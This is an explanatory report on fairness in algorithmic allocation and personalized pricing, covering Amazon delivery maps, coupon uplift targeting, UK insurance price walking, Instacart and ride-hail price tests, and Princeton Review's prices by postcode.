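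Tesla released its Full Self-Driving beta in October 2021 to roughly 1,000 owners with a perfect safety score of 100, so a driver who scored 96 had to wait. It later lowered the required score, and in November 2022 it opened the beta to anyone in North America who had bought the software and asked for access.

Tesla's formula contains no protected characteristic, and the business reason is easy to accept, since careful drivers are safer testers. But the score depends on the road as well as the driver. Someone who commutes through a crowded city will brake hard for pedestrians and double-parked vans more often than an equally careful driver who covers the same distance on an empty highway. Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than white Americans to live in large cities, so the score could have disadvantaged Black and Hispanic owners. Tesla could have checked by comparing drivers with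 the same accident record in different surroundings, but it has published no such comparison. No independent audit by race, sex, age or disability has appeared either.

### Tickets for verified fans

Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller in the United States, developed its Verified Fan system to counter resellers and the bots they use to buy in bulk. People register days before a sale. Software screens out accounts that look like bots, and the people Ticketmaster selects get a code that admits them to the sale.

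The way fans are selected after screening has varied. For Taylor Swift's 2018 tour, fans could move up the ranking by buying her album or merchandise or by watching her videos. When 3.5 million people registered for her next tour, in 2022, Ticketmaster sent codes to about 1.5 million and put the other 2 million on a waiting list, with some preference for people who had held tickets to concerts canceled because of the pandemic. For Beyoncé's 2023 tour, it announced a "lottery-style" process to choose among registered fans if too many signed up.

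A random draw treats the people who enter it equally, but the screening beforehand may not. Ticketmaster doesn't publish how its software recognizes bots, since resellers could use that information to avoid detection. If new accounts, shared addresses or prepaid phones count as suspicious, the software may reject real fans who are young, live with several relatives or have little money. A fan rejected by mistake can't tell this from bad luck in the draw. Ticketmaster has not released error rates by group.

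### Amazon's delivery maps

Outsiders can study a delivery map more easily than an upgrade list, because anyone can enter postcodes to see which ones the service covers and compare the results with census data. In April 2016 Bloomberg did this for Amazon's free same-day delivery, then available to Prime members in parts of 27 US metropolitan areas. According to GeekWire's summary of the analysis, Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live where the service was available. In New York, the service excluded the Bronx and some mostly Black neighborhoods in Queens.

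Boston's map was the strangest because it excluded three postcodes covering Roxbury, a central neighborhood that was about 59 percent Black and 15 percent white, but included the areas that border it on every side. Distance is a poor explanation for this gap. Amazon's vice president for global communications told Bloomberg that Roxbury was an "anomaly", according to Fortune (2016).

Amazon said that it had begun with postcodes where many Prime members lived, and that ethnic composition played no part. *Is Amazon Prime Too White?* (Brueck, 2016) quotes a statement in which the company listed as factors the distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime members and whether its carriers could deliver until 9 pm every day. Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race to draw the maps.

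Each of Amazon's reasons makes commercial sense. A van that drops off 150 parcels in a few streets costs much less per parcel than one that drops off 30. But the number of members in an area is a proxy for income and, in segregated cities, also for race. Income does not fully explain the gaps. Brueck reports that household incomes in some excluded neighborhoods were as high as in covered ones or higher, and *Spatial Fairness* (2024), a survey of research on unequal treatment of places, cites the same investigation for the same conclusion. Past membership may also have been low in places where Amazon had never offered fast delivery.

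The Bloomberg analysis was limited because it counted residents whether or not they subscribed. A count of paying members without same-day service would show how many customers received less than their neighbors for the same fee, but only Amazon had those figures.

About three hours after the mayor's office sent an email saying that Amazon would stick to its policy, the company announced that it would serve Roxbury. Within weeks it had promised to cover every postcode in every city where it offered the service, including any it added later, as Retail Dive reported from a statement obtained by the Congressional Black Caucus.

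Despite the 2016 promise, a dispute later arose over two postcodes in Washington, DC, 20019 and 20020, which lie east of the Anacostia River. In June 2022 Amazon stopped sending its own vans there and left deliveries to outside carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service. According to *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, from the DC Office of the Attorney General, more than 72 percent of Prime packages in the two postcodes arrived within two days in 2021. In 2023 the figure was 25 percent in one and 24 percent in the other, although the citywide share had risen to more than 74 percent. That rise makes a general slowdown an unlikely explanation.

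Amazon's spokesperson said the company made the change solely to keep drivers safe, and called the charge of discrimination or deception false. The company also told ABC News that since 2022, nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products had still reached members in the two postcodes within two days. The city stressed how much residents depended on deliveries. Nearly half had Prime, and there were few shops nearby.

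Low demand, the main explanation in 2016, could hardly apply to an area with that many members. The safety explanation could be tested with records of attacks on drivers for every postcode in the city. It would look weak if Amazon kept its vans in other postcodes with similar numbers of incidents, and strong if these two postcodes had far more incidents than the rest. Neither side has published such a comparison.

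The city's deception suit of December 2024 did not depend on one, and it ended in a settlement on October 1, 2026. The local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) published the attorney general's announcement in *DC AG*. Amazon will refund $7.25 million in membership fees, nearly half of what the affected residents paid during the exclusion, and pay the city $1 million in penalties. It resumed full service in April 2026. The agreement still allows Amazon to exclude areas in future, with safeguards so that customers can make an informed decision about subscribing. Residents of a future excluded area would know what they were buying but might still wait longer for parcels than people across the river.

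Companies can also build coverage into the objective of their delivery software. Chen, Thomas and Wang (2020), in *Same-Day Delivery with Fair Customer Service*, divide a city into regions and look for a policy that serves many customers overall while raising the service rate of the worst-served region. Raising that rate can reduce total deliveries. Suppose a near region sends in 100 requests a day and a far region 50, each far delivery takes as long as two near ones, and the vans have time for 100 near deliveries. If the company only wants to maximize deliveries, it makes all 100 in the near region and none in the far one. If it serves the same share of requests in both, it makes 50 in the near region and 25 in the far one, which is 25 fewer in total. It could also choose a policy in between.

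The loss may shrink with time. In the paper's simulations, when customers expected a high level of service, the fair policies eventually did better than the one that ignored fairness. That is plausible if customers who are repeatedly turned down stop asking. However, no delivery company has published the same comparison from its own operations.

### Lotteries and queues

A company that can't serve everyone could draw names, or serve whoever comes first. Suppose that 35,000 of the software company's 50,000 volunteers for 500 test places belong to group A and 15,000 to group B. If the company ranks them by spending, and spending differs between the groups as much as in the earlier threshold example, the places go overwhelmingly to A. The table compares this with three other methods. For the queue, 6 percent of A and 4 percent of B are assumed to be at a screen when registration opens, and for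 the membership rule, 40 percent of A and 20 percent of B are assumed to have subscribed for a year.

| Method | Places for A | Places for B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest spenders | 480 | 20 | 4% |
| Lottery among one-year members | 412 | 88 | 18% |
| First come, first served | 389 | 111 | 22% |
| Lottery among all volunteers | 350 | 150 | 30% |

The lottery figures are averages, and in a single draw among all volunteers B would usually get between 130 and 170 places. The order of the two middle rows depends entirely on the assumptions. B might do much worse in a queue that opens at 10 am on a weekday if its members more often have jobs where they cannot look at a phone.

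First come, first served favors people with free time, a fast connection and early news of the sale, and it puts people who fill in forms slowly because of a disability at a disadvantage, even though it seems neutral because it uses no information about the person. It is also the easiest method for bots to exploit. When Taylor Swift tickets went on sale in 2022, Ticketmaster's site received 3.5 billion requests, many of them from bots or from people without codes. An airline's list ordered by time of request would instead favor people who book early. Families often book months ahead and business travelers days ahead, so Elena would move above Frank.

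The lottery gives every entrant the same chance, regardless of past spending, but it ignores differences that matter. If the software company's best 500 testers would file three useful reports each and an average volunteer would file one, a random draw would yield about 500 reports, while a good ranking would yield 1,500. On the imagined flight with 12 empty seats, a draw among the 40 men and 40 women would give each of them a 15 percent chance and, on average, six seats to each sex. But the airline uses the seats to reward people for concentrating their travel with it, and passengers who can win one without doing so have less reason to stay loyal.

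A fair draw also does not help people who never enter, such as those who hear about the test after it closes or cannot afford a $450 console. A company could combine the methods, as Nintendo did in its Japanese sale. Nintendo required a minimum record of use, which kept out resellers, and drew names from the people who met the requirement. The argument is then about how high to set the minimum. In the table, dropping the one-year membership requirement raises B's places from 88 to 150, and a three-month requirement would probably give B a number between those two.

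## Who gets the coupon?

A first-class cabin has a fixed number of seats, but a store can email a coupon to every customer at almost no cost. The store's limit is the profit it loses when people who would have paid full price use a coupon. Airlines use upgrades to reward customers for what they have already spent, while a store that wants the most profit from its coupons sends them to people who will buy only if they get one.

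### When a coupon pays for itself

Suppose a shop earns $15 on a basket of groceries and can send any customer a coupon for $5 off, which cuts its profit on that basket to $10. An occasional shopper will buy this week with probability 0.3 without the coupon and 0.6 with it. On average the shop earns 0.3 × $15 = $4.50 from him if it sends nothing and 0.6 × $10 = $6.00 if it sends the coupon, so it sends the coupon. A regular customer will buy with probability 0.8 without the coupon and 0.9 with it. The shop earns an average of $12.00 from her if it sends nothing and $9.00 if it sends the coupon, so it sends her nothing. The coupon would make her only slightly more likely to buy, and the shop would usually be taking $5 off a purchase she would have made anyway.

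The table adds two more shoppers.

| Shopper | Chance of buying, no coupon | Chance of buying, coupon | Profit, no coupon | Profit, coupon | Gets it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 0.30 | 0.60 | $4.50 | $6.00 | Yes |
| Regular | 0.80 | 0.90 | $12.00 | $9.00 | No |
| No other store nearby | 0.95 | 0.96 | $14.25 | $9.60 | No |
| Very short of money | 0.05 | 0.07 | $0.75 | $0.70 | No |

With these figures, the coupon is profitable only if it raises the chance of buying by more than half. This rules out the shop's best customers, because anyone who already buys more than two times in three would need a chance above 1. It also rules out the poorest shopper in the table, who has so little to spend that $5 off hardly changes what she can buy.

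The shopper with no other store nearby pays full price every week. If a rival opened across the street, her chance of buying without a coupon might fall to 0.5, and with one it might be 0.8. The shop would then earn an average of $7.50 without the coupon and $8.00 with it, so it would start giving her coupons, even though her income and needs had not changed.

Marketers call the added chance of a purchase "uplift". Companies can't observe the same shopper in the same week both with and without a coupon, so they often estimate uplift by sending coupons to randomly chosen customers and comparing them with similar people who got none. They may also have a limited budget. *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026) describes a system that divides the uplift by the coupon's expected cost, picks the coupon value with the highest ratio, and issues nothing if that ratio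 is below a set threshold. In the example, a dollar of discount leads to 0.1 extra purchases from the occasional shopper and about 0.02 from the regular one. At a margin of $15, the shop breaks even at about 0.07 extra purchases per dollar, and a shop with a small budget would set its threshold higher.

### Targeting in practice

A large experiment shows that sellers can do this profitably. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes the experiment, run at a US online home-decor retailer that emails customers a daily coupon for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 percent off. The retailer's old system grouped people mostly by how long they had been customers and how much they spent on average. The new one estimated each customer's chance of buying that day and how much a bigger discount would raise it. The retailer randomly split 20 million customers between the two systems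 and gave both the same promotional budget. Over 11 days, the new system brought in 4.5 percent more revenue.

The number of 12 percent coupons rose by about 12 percent, while revenue from them tripled. That suggests the system was giving the small discount to people who would have bought anyway. The number of 20 percent coupons rose by only 3 percent, and revenue from them rose by about 20 percent.

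The model predicted that discounts would most influence customers who clicked on the retailer's emails, had recently looked at their shopping carts, and had often used coupons. Its 61 inputs covered purchases, browsing, emails, past coupons and the day of the week, but no demographic traits. The best discounts therefore tended to go to people who spend time looking for bargains. A customer who works two jobs and deletes marketing emails unread would tend to get a smaller discount, and the difference between the best and worst coupon is $40 on a $400 rug. But people with little money may be among the keenest bargain hunters. The retailer shared only overall revenue and profit, without a breakdown by type of customer, so the experiment cannot show which effect was larger.

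The size of a coupon also depends on timing. Customers who had received a large discount in the previous week responded less to the next one, so the system tended to follow a good coupon with worse ones. In a theoretical model of this effect, Baek and colleagues proved that the seller profits most from a repeating cycle of several days of poor offers followed by a better one. Two identical customers could therefore get different coupons on the same morning if they are at different points in the cycle. An auditor comparing groups should follow them for several weeks.

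A newer system comes close to estimating willingness to pay. *LCM-Promo* (Midavaine, Fok and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model adapted for iFood, a food-delivery service in Brazil, to predict the smallest discount at which a lapsed customer would order again. In a one-month test against iFood's previous method, orders rose by 1 percent per customer reached and the cost of promotions fell by 6 percent, so the company gained mainly by giving less away. The system averages its predictions over more than 1,000 clusters of customers, compared with about 50 segments before, so it does not set a discount for each person separately.

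Many companies aim retention offers at the customers most likely to leave, but an offer may not persuade those customers to stay. The American Marketing Association describes field studies by the marketing scholar Eva Ascarza in which targeting customers by their sensitivity to the offer, rather than by their risk of leaving, cut the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, offers to the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

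### What sellers can target on Instacart

Instacart, a North American service for ordering groceries from local stores, lets retailers choose which customers get their discounts. Instacart's *Creating a promotion group* lists people with fewer than five Instacart purchases, people new to a product category, people who buy the category from another retailer, people who look at it without buying, lapsed customers, people who have never ordered from the retailer, and loyal buyers. A retailer can combine several of these groups. Most of them consist of people who buy little or nothing from the retailer, but a store can choose to reward its regular customers instead.

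Retailers can also target customers by region or loyalty membership, or upload their own customer list, according to Instacart's *Offer structure*. The list is the most flexible option because a retailer could compile it from anything it knows or guesses about people, including their income.

Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank that campaigns against these practices, says Instacart also uses three other inputs: how close a customer is to a competing store, the customer's habits in physical stores, and the weather. Neither guide offers distance to a competitor as a setting, but a retailer can get much the same result by putting stores with a rival nearby into what Instacart calls a store group and running the promotion only there. Shoppers without a competing store nearby would then never see the offer.

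It is less clear whether demographic data affect who gets a coupon. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) points to patents from Eversight, a pricing-software company that Instacart bought in 2022, which mention age, gender, household size and income. Instacart said the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". That is plausible, because companies often patent more than they build, and a patent is weak evidence of what a system does. Instacart also told Groundwork Collaborative that its price tests used no personal data, but that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts. Instacart stopped the price tests in December 2025, but according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, it still lets stores and brands test promotions on shoppers.

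### Kroger's "non-loyal" customer

Hazem Salem, the Oregon man whose Kroger profile was wrong in almost every entry, is the kind of shopper an uplift model is designed to identify. He lives a few blocks from a Kroger-owned store but buys most of his family's food at a cheaper chain farther away, and goes to Kroger for a few special brands. A good coupon might well shift some of his spending to Kroger. Yet Kroger labels him "non-loyal", and Consumer Reports concluded in 2025 that he was likely to get fewer of the chain's best discounts.

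If that is right, Kroger uses at least some of its offers to reward past loyalty, as airlines do. One possible reason is that food brands fund many grocery coupons, and a brand gains when a regular Kroger shopper switches to it from a rival brand, even if Kroger sells no more groceries. However, Consumer Reports did not compare the coupons that different customers received, and Kroger refused to disclose how it defines loyalty or how many members qualify.

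Kroger told Consumer Reports that purchase history is the "most determinative factor" in its offers, and that it may also use demographic data or online behavior to filter who gets them. Salem's profile put his income at $66,000, when he earns more than $100,000, and listed a high school education, when he has a college degree. A filter that uses such guesses could send coupons to the wrong people even if its rule were fair. Kroger says customers can ask for corrections, but many of the shoppers Consumer Reports spoke to did not know that the company collects this information.

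### The loyalty penalty in British insurance

A grocer's loyal customers may miss a discount, but for years many British insurers charged loyal customers more. They sold home or motor insurance at a low first-year premium and raised it at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, found that most firms used complex techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch and factored this into their prices. Some also made it hard to leave, for example by requiring a phone call to cancel automatic renewal.

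In September 2020 the FCA published its final study of the market and proposed remedies. About Manchester's *Six million people may be paying £1.2 billion too much* reported the regulator's estimate of the harm, which works out at about £200 a person. People who paid high premiums were less likely to understand insurance or how renewing affected their price. The consultancy Oxera, summarizing the regulator's 2019 interim report, adds that a third of consumers who paid high prices had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common such characteristics are among all policyholders. Age is a more obvious concern, because a 22-year-old cannot have been a customer long enough to face the maximum penalty if it grows with each year they stay.

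Since January 1, 2022, insurers may not charge a customer more to renew home or motor cover than they would charge that customer to buy it as a new customer through the same sales channel. If an insurer would quote a new online customer £300, it can't charge £400 to renew the policy of someone who bought online five years ago and has the same house and risk. Insurers are still free to set the price for new customers.

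Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) evaluated the reform for the FCA in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. Existing home insurance customers paid on average £95.38 more than new ones before the reform and £49.17 more after it. The evaluation does not treat the remaining gap as evidence of widespread price walking. When the FCA looked into individual firms that reported such patterns, it generally found technical errors or an acceptable explanation.

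The motor figures are harder to interpret because customers who renew are on average much lower risk than new ones and should pay less. Before the reform they paid only £20.76 less, which suggests they were overpaying for their risk. Afterward they paid £109.19 less. The average price rose by £111.14 for new customers and £22.71 for existing ones, in a period of high inflation.

Chan and colleagues estimated what prices would have been without the reform, to separate its effect from inflation. They found that it lowered the average motor premium by £6.63 per policy, saving about £1.6 billion over ten years, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted savings of £2.5 billion in motor insurance and about £1.7 billion in home insurance, where the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on prices. The evaluation concluded that price walking had declined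 in both markets. People who used to switch every year to get the introductory price are the most likely to have lost from the ban.

### Discounts that need a smartphone

Some discounts are open to anyone who can use an app. A shelf label may advertise a "digital deal" that shoppers have to activate on a phone, and a customer without one pays full price for the same item. In 2025 San Diego decided to regulate the practice. *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 3 of the San Diego Municipal Code* (City of San Diego, 2025) states that such offers often put seniors, low-income households and nonnative English speakers at a disadvantage. KPBS (2025), a local broadcaster, cites a 2022 report that more than 53,000 households in the city had no internet access, mostly those of older people, people with low incomes and people without college degrees.

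The city's list omits disabled shoppers, although a blind customer with a good phone may still be unable to use an app that doesn't work with screen readers. Counting households without internet access misses such customers, as well as people who have a connection but find the app too confusing.

These exclusions are not always profitable. Suppose the occasional shopper in the first example is a pensioner without a smartphone. The store would earn $6.00 from her with the coupon and $4.50 without it, so it earns $1.50 less by offering the discount only in the app. Stores usually limit discounts to an app to cut costs or collect data. Consumer Reports quotes the loyalty director of the grocery chain Stop & Shop, who said that digital coupons can be more generous because paper ones cost more to handle. An app also records who looked at each offer.

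San Diego's rule took effect on October 1, 2025. It covers any discount that a grocery store offers exclusively through an app, a website, a QR code, email or text message, and it exempts online-only grocers. An earlier draft would have required paper coupons. After talks with the industry, the city accepted other "in-store alternatives" (City of San Diego, 2025). The rule's sponsor on the city council suggested booklets of coupons near the registers.

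Richard Bailey, a former mayor of nearby Coronado, objected that most discounts come from manufacturers, and that some of their codes are available too briefly for stores to practically print them (Times of San Diego, 2025). The state grocers' association predicted that stores would reduce or even eliminate coupons, according to a story carried by ArcaMax. One could test this prediction by counting the offers in San Diego stores before and after the rule and comparing them with offers in a neighboring city's stores.

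### Is a discount for some a surcharge for others?

Companies usually describe all this as discounting. Kroger, for instance, says it personalizes offers but never prices. The label has legal consequences because Maryland's new pricing law exempts promotional offers and loyalty programs. Hepner and Nguyen (2026), in *How to Actually Ban Surveillance Pricing*, argue that a personalized discount is indistinguishable in practice from a personalized price. They give the example of a company that sells a toothbrush for anything between $2 and $10. A customer who pays $9.99 has technically received a discount, even if someone else paid $2.

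A price of $20 with a $5 coupon for some customers is arithmetically the same as a price of $15 with a $5 surcharge for the rest. But a customer who gets no coupon is worse off only if she would otherwise have paid less, so the useful comparison is with the price the shop would charge if it had to treat everyone alike.

The shop in the earlier example has 100 regular customers, who buy with probability 0.8, or 0.9 with $5 off. Its other customers are occasional shoppers, who buy with probability 0.3, or 0.6 with $5 off. The table shows the shop's expected profit.

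| Customers | Full price for all | $5 off for all | $5 off for occasional shoppers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 regular, 100 occasional | $1,650 | $1,500 | $1,800 |
| 100 regular, 300 occasional | $2,550 | $2,700 | $3,000 |

With 100 occasional shoppers, a shop that could not target its coupons would charge everyone full price, so targeting costs the regulars nothing and the coupon is an ordinary discount. With 300, the shop would give everyone $5 off, so targeting makes each regular pay $5 more per purchase than she otherwise would, which is in effect a surcharge. The coupon looks the same to customers in both cases. A shop that had to offer its coupon to everyone would drop it in the first case, as the San Diego grocers warned, and keep it in the second.

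The shop may also raise its full price once it can send coupons to the people who would object, so an advertised "original" price is a poor guide to what anyone has saved. In Groundwork Collaborative's tests on Instacart, all the shoppers at one Seattle store saw the same crackers for $3.99, but the original price shown ranged from $5.93 to $6.69, which made the apparent saving anywhere from $1.94 to $2.70. Tests for unequal treatment should therefore compare final prices rather than discounts.

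The British ban is a rare case in which a regulator forced sellers to give up one kind of targeted discount. Motor premiums were slightly lower on average than they would have been without the ban, as estimated in the evaluation. This suggests that existing customers had been paying a surcharge and that not all of it funded cheap deals for new ones. The evidence on home insurance is too weak to support a conclusion.

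Discounting from a real list price still differs from setting a separate price for each person. A list price that many people actually pay is a public ceiling, and shoppers can use it to compare stores. Hepner and Nguyen would protect discounts that the seller advertises publicly, with clear terms that apply equally to everyone eligible. A senior discount easily meets those conditions. A coupon based on uplift would have trouble meeting them, because a shop can hardly advertise money off for people who would otherwise not buy when its regulars could qualify by staying away for a few weeks.

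## Do people pay different prices for the same thing?

Shoppers cannot see the prices other people are shown, so researchers outside a company have to get many people to look up the same thing and compare the results. Volunteers have done this for groceries and car rides. Other researchers have compared prices by location with census data to learn whether some groups tend to live where prices are higher.

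### Groceries on Instacart

In September 2025 Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the journalism organization More Perfect Union ran five tests of Instacart prices at two Target and three Safeway stores. In four of the tests, volunteers joined a video call, opened the same store on Instacart and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts. They chose pickup, or gave the store's own address, so that delivery to different homes could not affect the prices. Then they sent in screenshots and answered questions about themselves. In the fifth test, 14 participants whose data the researchers used sat together in a conference room in Washington, DC. Their results looked the same as those from the other tests, so the volunteers' different locations probably did not cause the price differences.

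Of the 437 people who took part, 193 provided usable data; many of the others sent incomplete screenshots or picked the wrong product. Among the items participants looked up, 74 percent had more than one price. On those items, the highest price averaged 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. Whole baskets varied by about 7 percent. At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups. Shoppers in the same group saw the same price for every item, and the groups' totals ranged from $81.24 to $86.78.

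Groundwork Collaborative calculated that such a difference could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That figure applies to a household that always gets the most expensive basket, compared with one that always gets the cheapest. If the groups change from one test to the next, the high and low prices a household gets will largely cancel out. One shopper with the lowest total still had the highest price for peanut butter and baby carrots.

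Instacart denied that its tests used personal data. It told the researchers that it assigned customers to price groups at random and ran the tests for only 10 retailers. It also said that "most customers see the standard price", with a few seeing slightly more or less. The data fit that description, but the standard price could be the high one or the low one. At the Seattle Safeway, 62 percent of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of its four prices, so a minority was getting a discount. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, a minority was paying extra. Nearly 63 percent saw one of the two lowest totals, $84.43 or $84.81, while 13 percent saw $90.47.

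Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and been testing how large that charge should be. So in Target's case, Instacart was choosing the prices itself.

### Why a random test shows no group gap

The researchers compared average prices between groups defined by age, race, sex and income, for whole baskets and for single items. They also used regressions to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. All the differences were small, and chance alone could easily have produced them.

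A random price test should give this result, just as chance evened out the average prices for men and women in the web shop's test. The finding therefore supports Instacart's account, though a study of this size can miss a modest gap. If basket totals typically differ from a store's average by 2.5 percent, and 20 of the 193 participants belong to a minority group, that group's average would have to differ from everyone else's by about 1.2 percent to be statistically significant. That is about $200 a year on the $17,424 grocery budget behind the $1,200 estimate.

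The participants were mostly Consumer Reports members and followers of More Perfect Union, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not represent the US population. All of them could use a video call, a grocery app and a survey form in the same hour. If prices were assigned at random, the unrepresentative sample matters little, because people outside it would have had the same chance of getting each price. It would matter if Instacart's software treated some kinds of customer differently and the sample included few of them. The 74 percent figure also comes from only five stores. In November 2025, another 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found signs of similar tests at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

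Because everyone in a test shopped at the same store, the design could not detect differences between stores, such as a retailer charging more in one district than another. A random test can even lead to such differences later. On an earnings call in 2024, Instacart's chief executive said its pricing software helps find the product categories where customers are more sensitive to price and set prices accordingly. If a retailer learns that shoppers at one store keep buying eggs when the price goes up, it can raise the price there for everybody. The new price would burden whichever group lives near that store, even though the test favored no group.

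Instacart ended all item price tests on December 22, 2025, within weeks of the study. It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same time from the same store will see the same prices. Retailers may still set different prices for different stores. According to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the testing service had been available to retailers since 2023, and Instacart declined to say how many customers the service might have affected.

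### Uber and Lyft fares

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports used a similar method to test the two largest US ride-hailing apps. For *Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 174 volunteers checked prices on dozens of routes in 18 states. The main test covered 30 of these routes, 15 on each app. Volunteers away from the pickup point entered the same start and destination, generally within six minutes of one another, and took screenshots of the offers. In Portland, Oregon, volunteers also bought rides in person.

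On the 30 routes, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4 percent. Consumer Reports first published a median of 49.8 percent, which early news coverage rounded to 50. Uber then found that two volunteers had entered a wrong address and a third had priced Uber Reserve trips, which customers book ahead, usually at a higher price. Consumer Reports removed the faulty prices and recalculated the median.

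Price gaps remained large on some routes. For an 18-mile Lyft trip across the Kansas City area, about half of the 55 volunteers saw a price of roughly $40, seven saw less than $31, and the highest price was around $65. Consumer Reports counted 29 different prices on one Kansas City route.

### Testing the companies' objections

Uber's main objection, in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), is that two requests for the same route are different trips, because demand, traffic and the supply of drivers can change within seconds. A screenshot shows only the minute when the volunteer took it, not when the app requested the fare. Uber also holds a fare for a while so that it does not change while the rider decides. Two volunteers could therefore request fares at different moments, get different fares and send in screenshots marked with the same minute.

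Fares may have changed between requests, which is a fair criticism of the design and could explain many of the smaller gaps. On a Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 volunteers all took their screenshots at 8:26 pm. Before discounts, some had a fare of $12.92 or $12.94 and the others $14.99. A single market update between the first and last requests would be enough to produce these two groups. After discounts, the same volunteers saw fares from $2.28 to $14.99, which a change in traffic does not explain.

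Discounts account for much of the price difference elsewhere too. On an Uber route near Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded their fares at 5:47 pm. Before discounts, the fares were about $55, $57, $58 or $60, a difference of about 9 percent between lowest and highest. Thirteen of the volunteers got a promotion, and the final prices ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a difference of 38 percent.

Uber also points out that in the data it received, more than 80 percent of the fares before discounts were within 5 percent of the median. Uber and the critics of both companies can be right about the same numbers. Suppose 50 people check the price of the same ride. Forty see $40, five see $32 after a discount, and five see $46. Eighty percent of them see the median price, yet the highest price is 44 percent above the lowest. The gap between the highest and lowest prices measures how unequal prices can get.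 It is a poor guide to what a typical rider pays, and a few mistakes can change it a lot, as the correction confirmed.

Both companies suggested that the test itself raised fares, because dozens of people asking for the same ride would look like a rush of customers. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who once audited the two companies' pricing for San Francisco, doubted that a few dozen people could raise fares that much outside peak times. On one Uber route in Florida, more than 40 riders saw a fare between $65.93 and $65.99, which also counts against the companies' explanation, since a surge that was building as they asked would probably have produced a wider range of fares. One rider on the same route, however, had a fare of $98.95 before his discount. Neither a discount nor a small difference in timing readily explains a starting price 50 percent above everybody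 else's.

A smaller test, for CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms*, reduced differences in time and place by having eight people price five rides on their phones, side by side in a Los Angeles conference room. Their fares often differed by only a couple of cents, which favors Uber's account of ordinary base fares. But if one rider in ten gets an unusual price, there is about a 43 percent chance that a group of eight includes no such rider. One volunteer with a 5 percent Lyft discount still saw a price about 50 cents higher than people without the discount.

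Uber could settle the timing dispute. Its published comment said the data were too limited to match with its own records, but according to Consumer Reports, by June 25, 2026, Uber had used those data to re-identify the volunteers and their prices. Derek Kravitz, the study's lead reporter, said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) that Uber had done so for all 174. With those matches, Uber could also look up the second at which each fare request arrived and how many drivers were nearby.

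### Personal data and group differences in ride fares

Both companies deny using personal data to set base fares, and Consumer Reports does not dispute this. But both acknowledge using such data to decide who gets discounts, and nearly half of the prices in the test came with an advertised discount. Uber told CBS News that it "does not personalize prices, period". That is true only if discounts don't count as part of the price, a distinction that may not matter to a rider near Phoenix who pays $56.96 while another pays $41.21.

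Consumer Reports judged 12.4 percent of the discounts fictitious because riders with no promotion got about the same fare. One volunteer in Florida saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95, the price that dozens of others saw without any discount. Uber replied that the discounted rider's trip may have started at a higher price, and that some crossed-out prices only show what the ride usually costs.

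Even for discounts, the test could not isolate the effect of personal data. According to The Capitol Forum, some volunteers had location settings on and others had them off, and some belonged to Uber One, a paid membership. Anyone can buy the membership and get its lower prices, so a price gap between members and other riders is not evidence that Uber studied their behavior.

Consumer Reports collected the volunteers' demographic information, but its article does not compare prices by race, sex, age or disability, so it doesn't show whether any protected group pays more. Uber says it doesn't use protected characteristics to set base fares or promotions. If that is true, it rules out the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but discounts could still be unequal between groups. For example, both companies send offers to win back people who have stopped riding. Gretchen Forsyth, a legally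 blind woman of 75 who lives near Las Vegas, told Consumer Reports that she relies on the apps for groceries and doctors' appointments. Someone who relies on the apps this way rarely stops riding for long, so she would seldom qualify for such an offer. Nobody has measured whether disabled riders as a group get fewer of these offers.

### Princeton Review's prices by postcode

The best-known finding of a racial gap in online prices dates from 2015. Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, sold online tutoring for the SAT, the US college entrance exam, and asked visitors for their postcode before showing a price. Harvard students noticed that the price depended on the postcode. Larson, Mattu and Angwin, journalists at the news organization ProPublica, then collected the price for every US postcode. *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting* reports that the most expensive package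 cost $6,600, $7,200, $7,800 or $8,400, depending on the postcode.

Larson and colleagues matched the prices to census data for 26,892 areas and left out about 6,000 where the data were poor. Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as other people to live where the company charged one of the higher prices. The highest price was 27 percent above the lowest. Residents of high-income areas were about twice as likely as others to be charged a higher price, so the gap for Asian residents might have only reflected income. To check this, they split the areas at the national median income. The ratio for Asian residents was 1.4 in the richer half and 2.2 in the poorer half, so income could not be the whole explanation. The result also held when they left out New York City.

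According to ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price from Princeton Review*, residents of one postcode in Flushing, New York, saw Princeton Review's highest price. The postcode was 70.5 percent Asian and had a median household income of $41,884. Affluent parts of Dallas had the lowest price.

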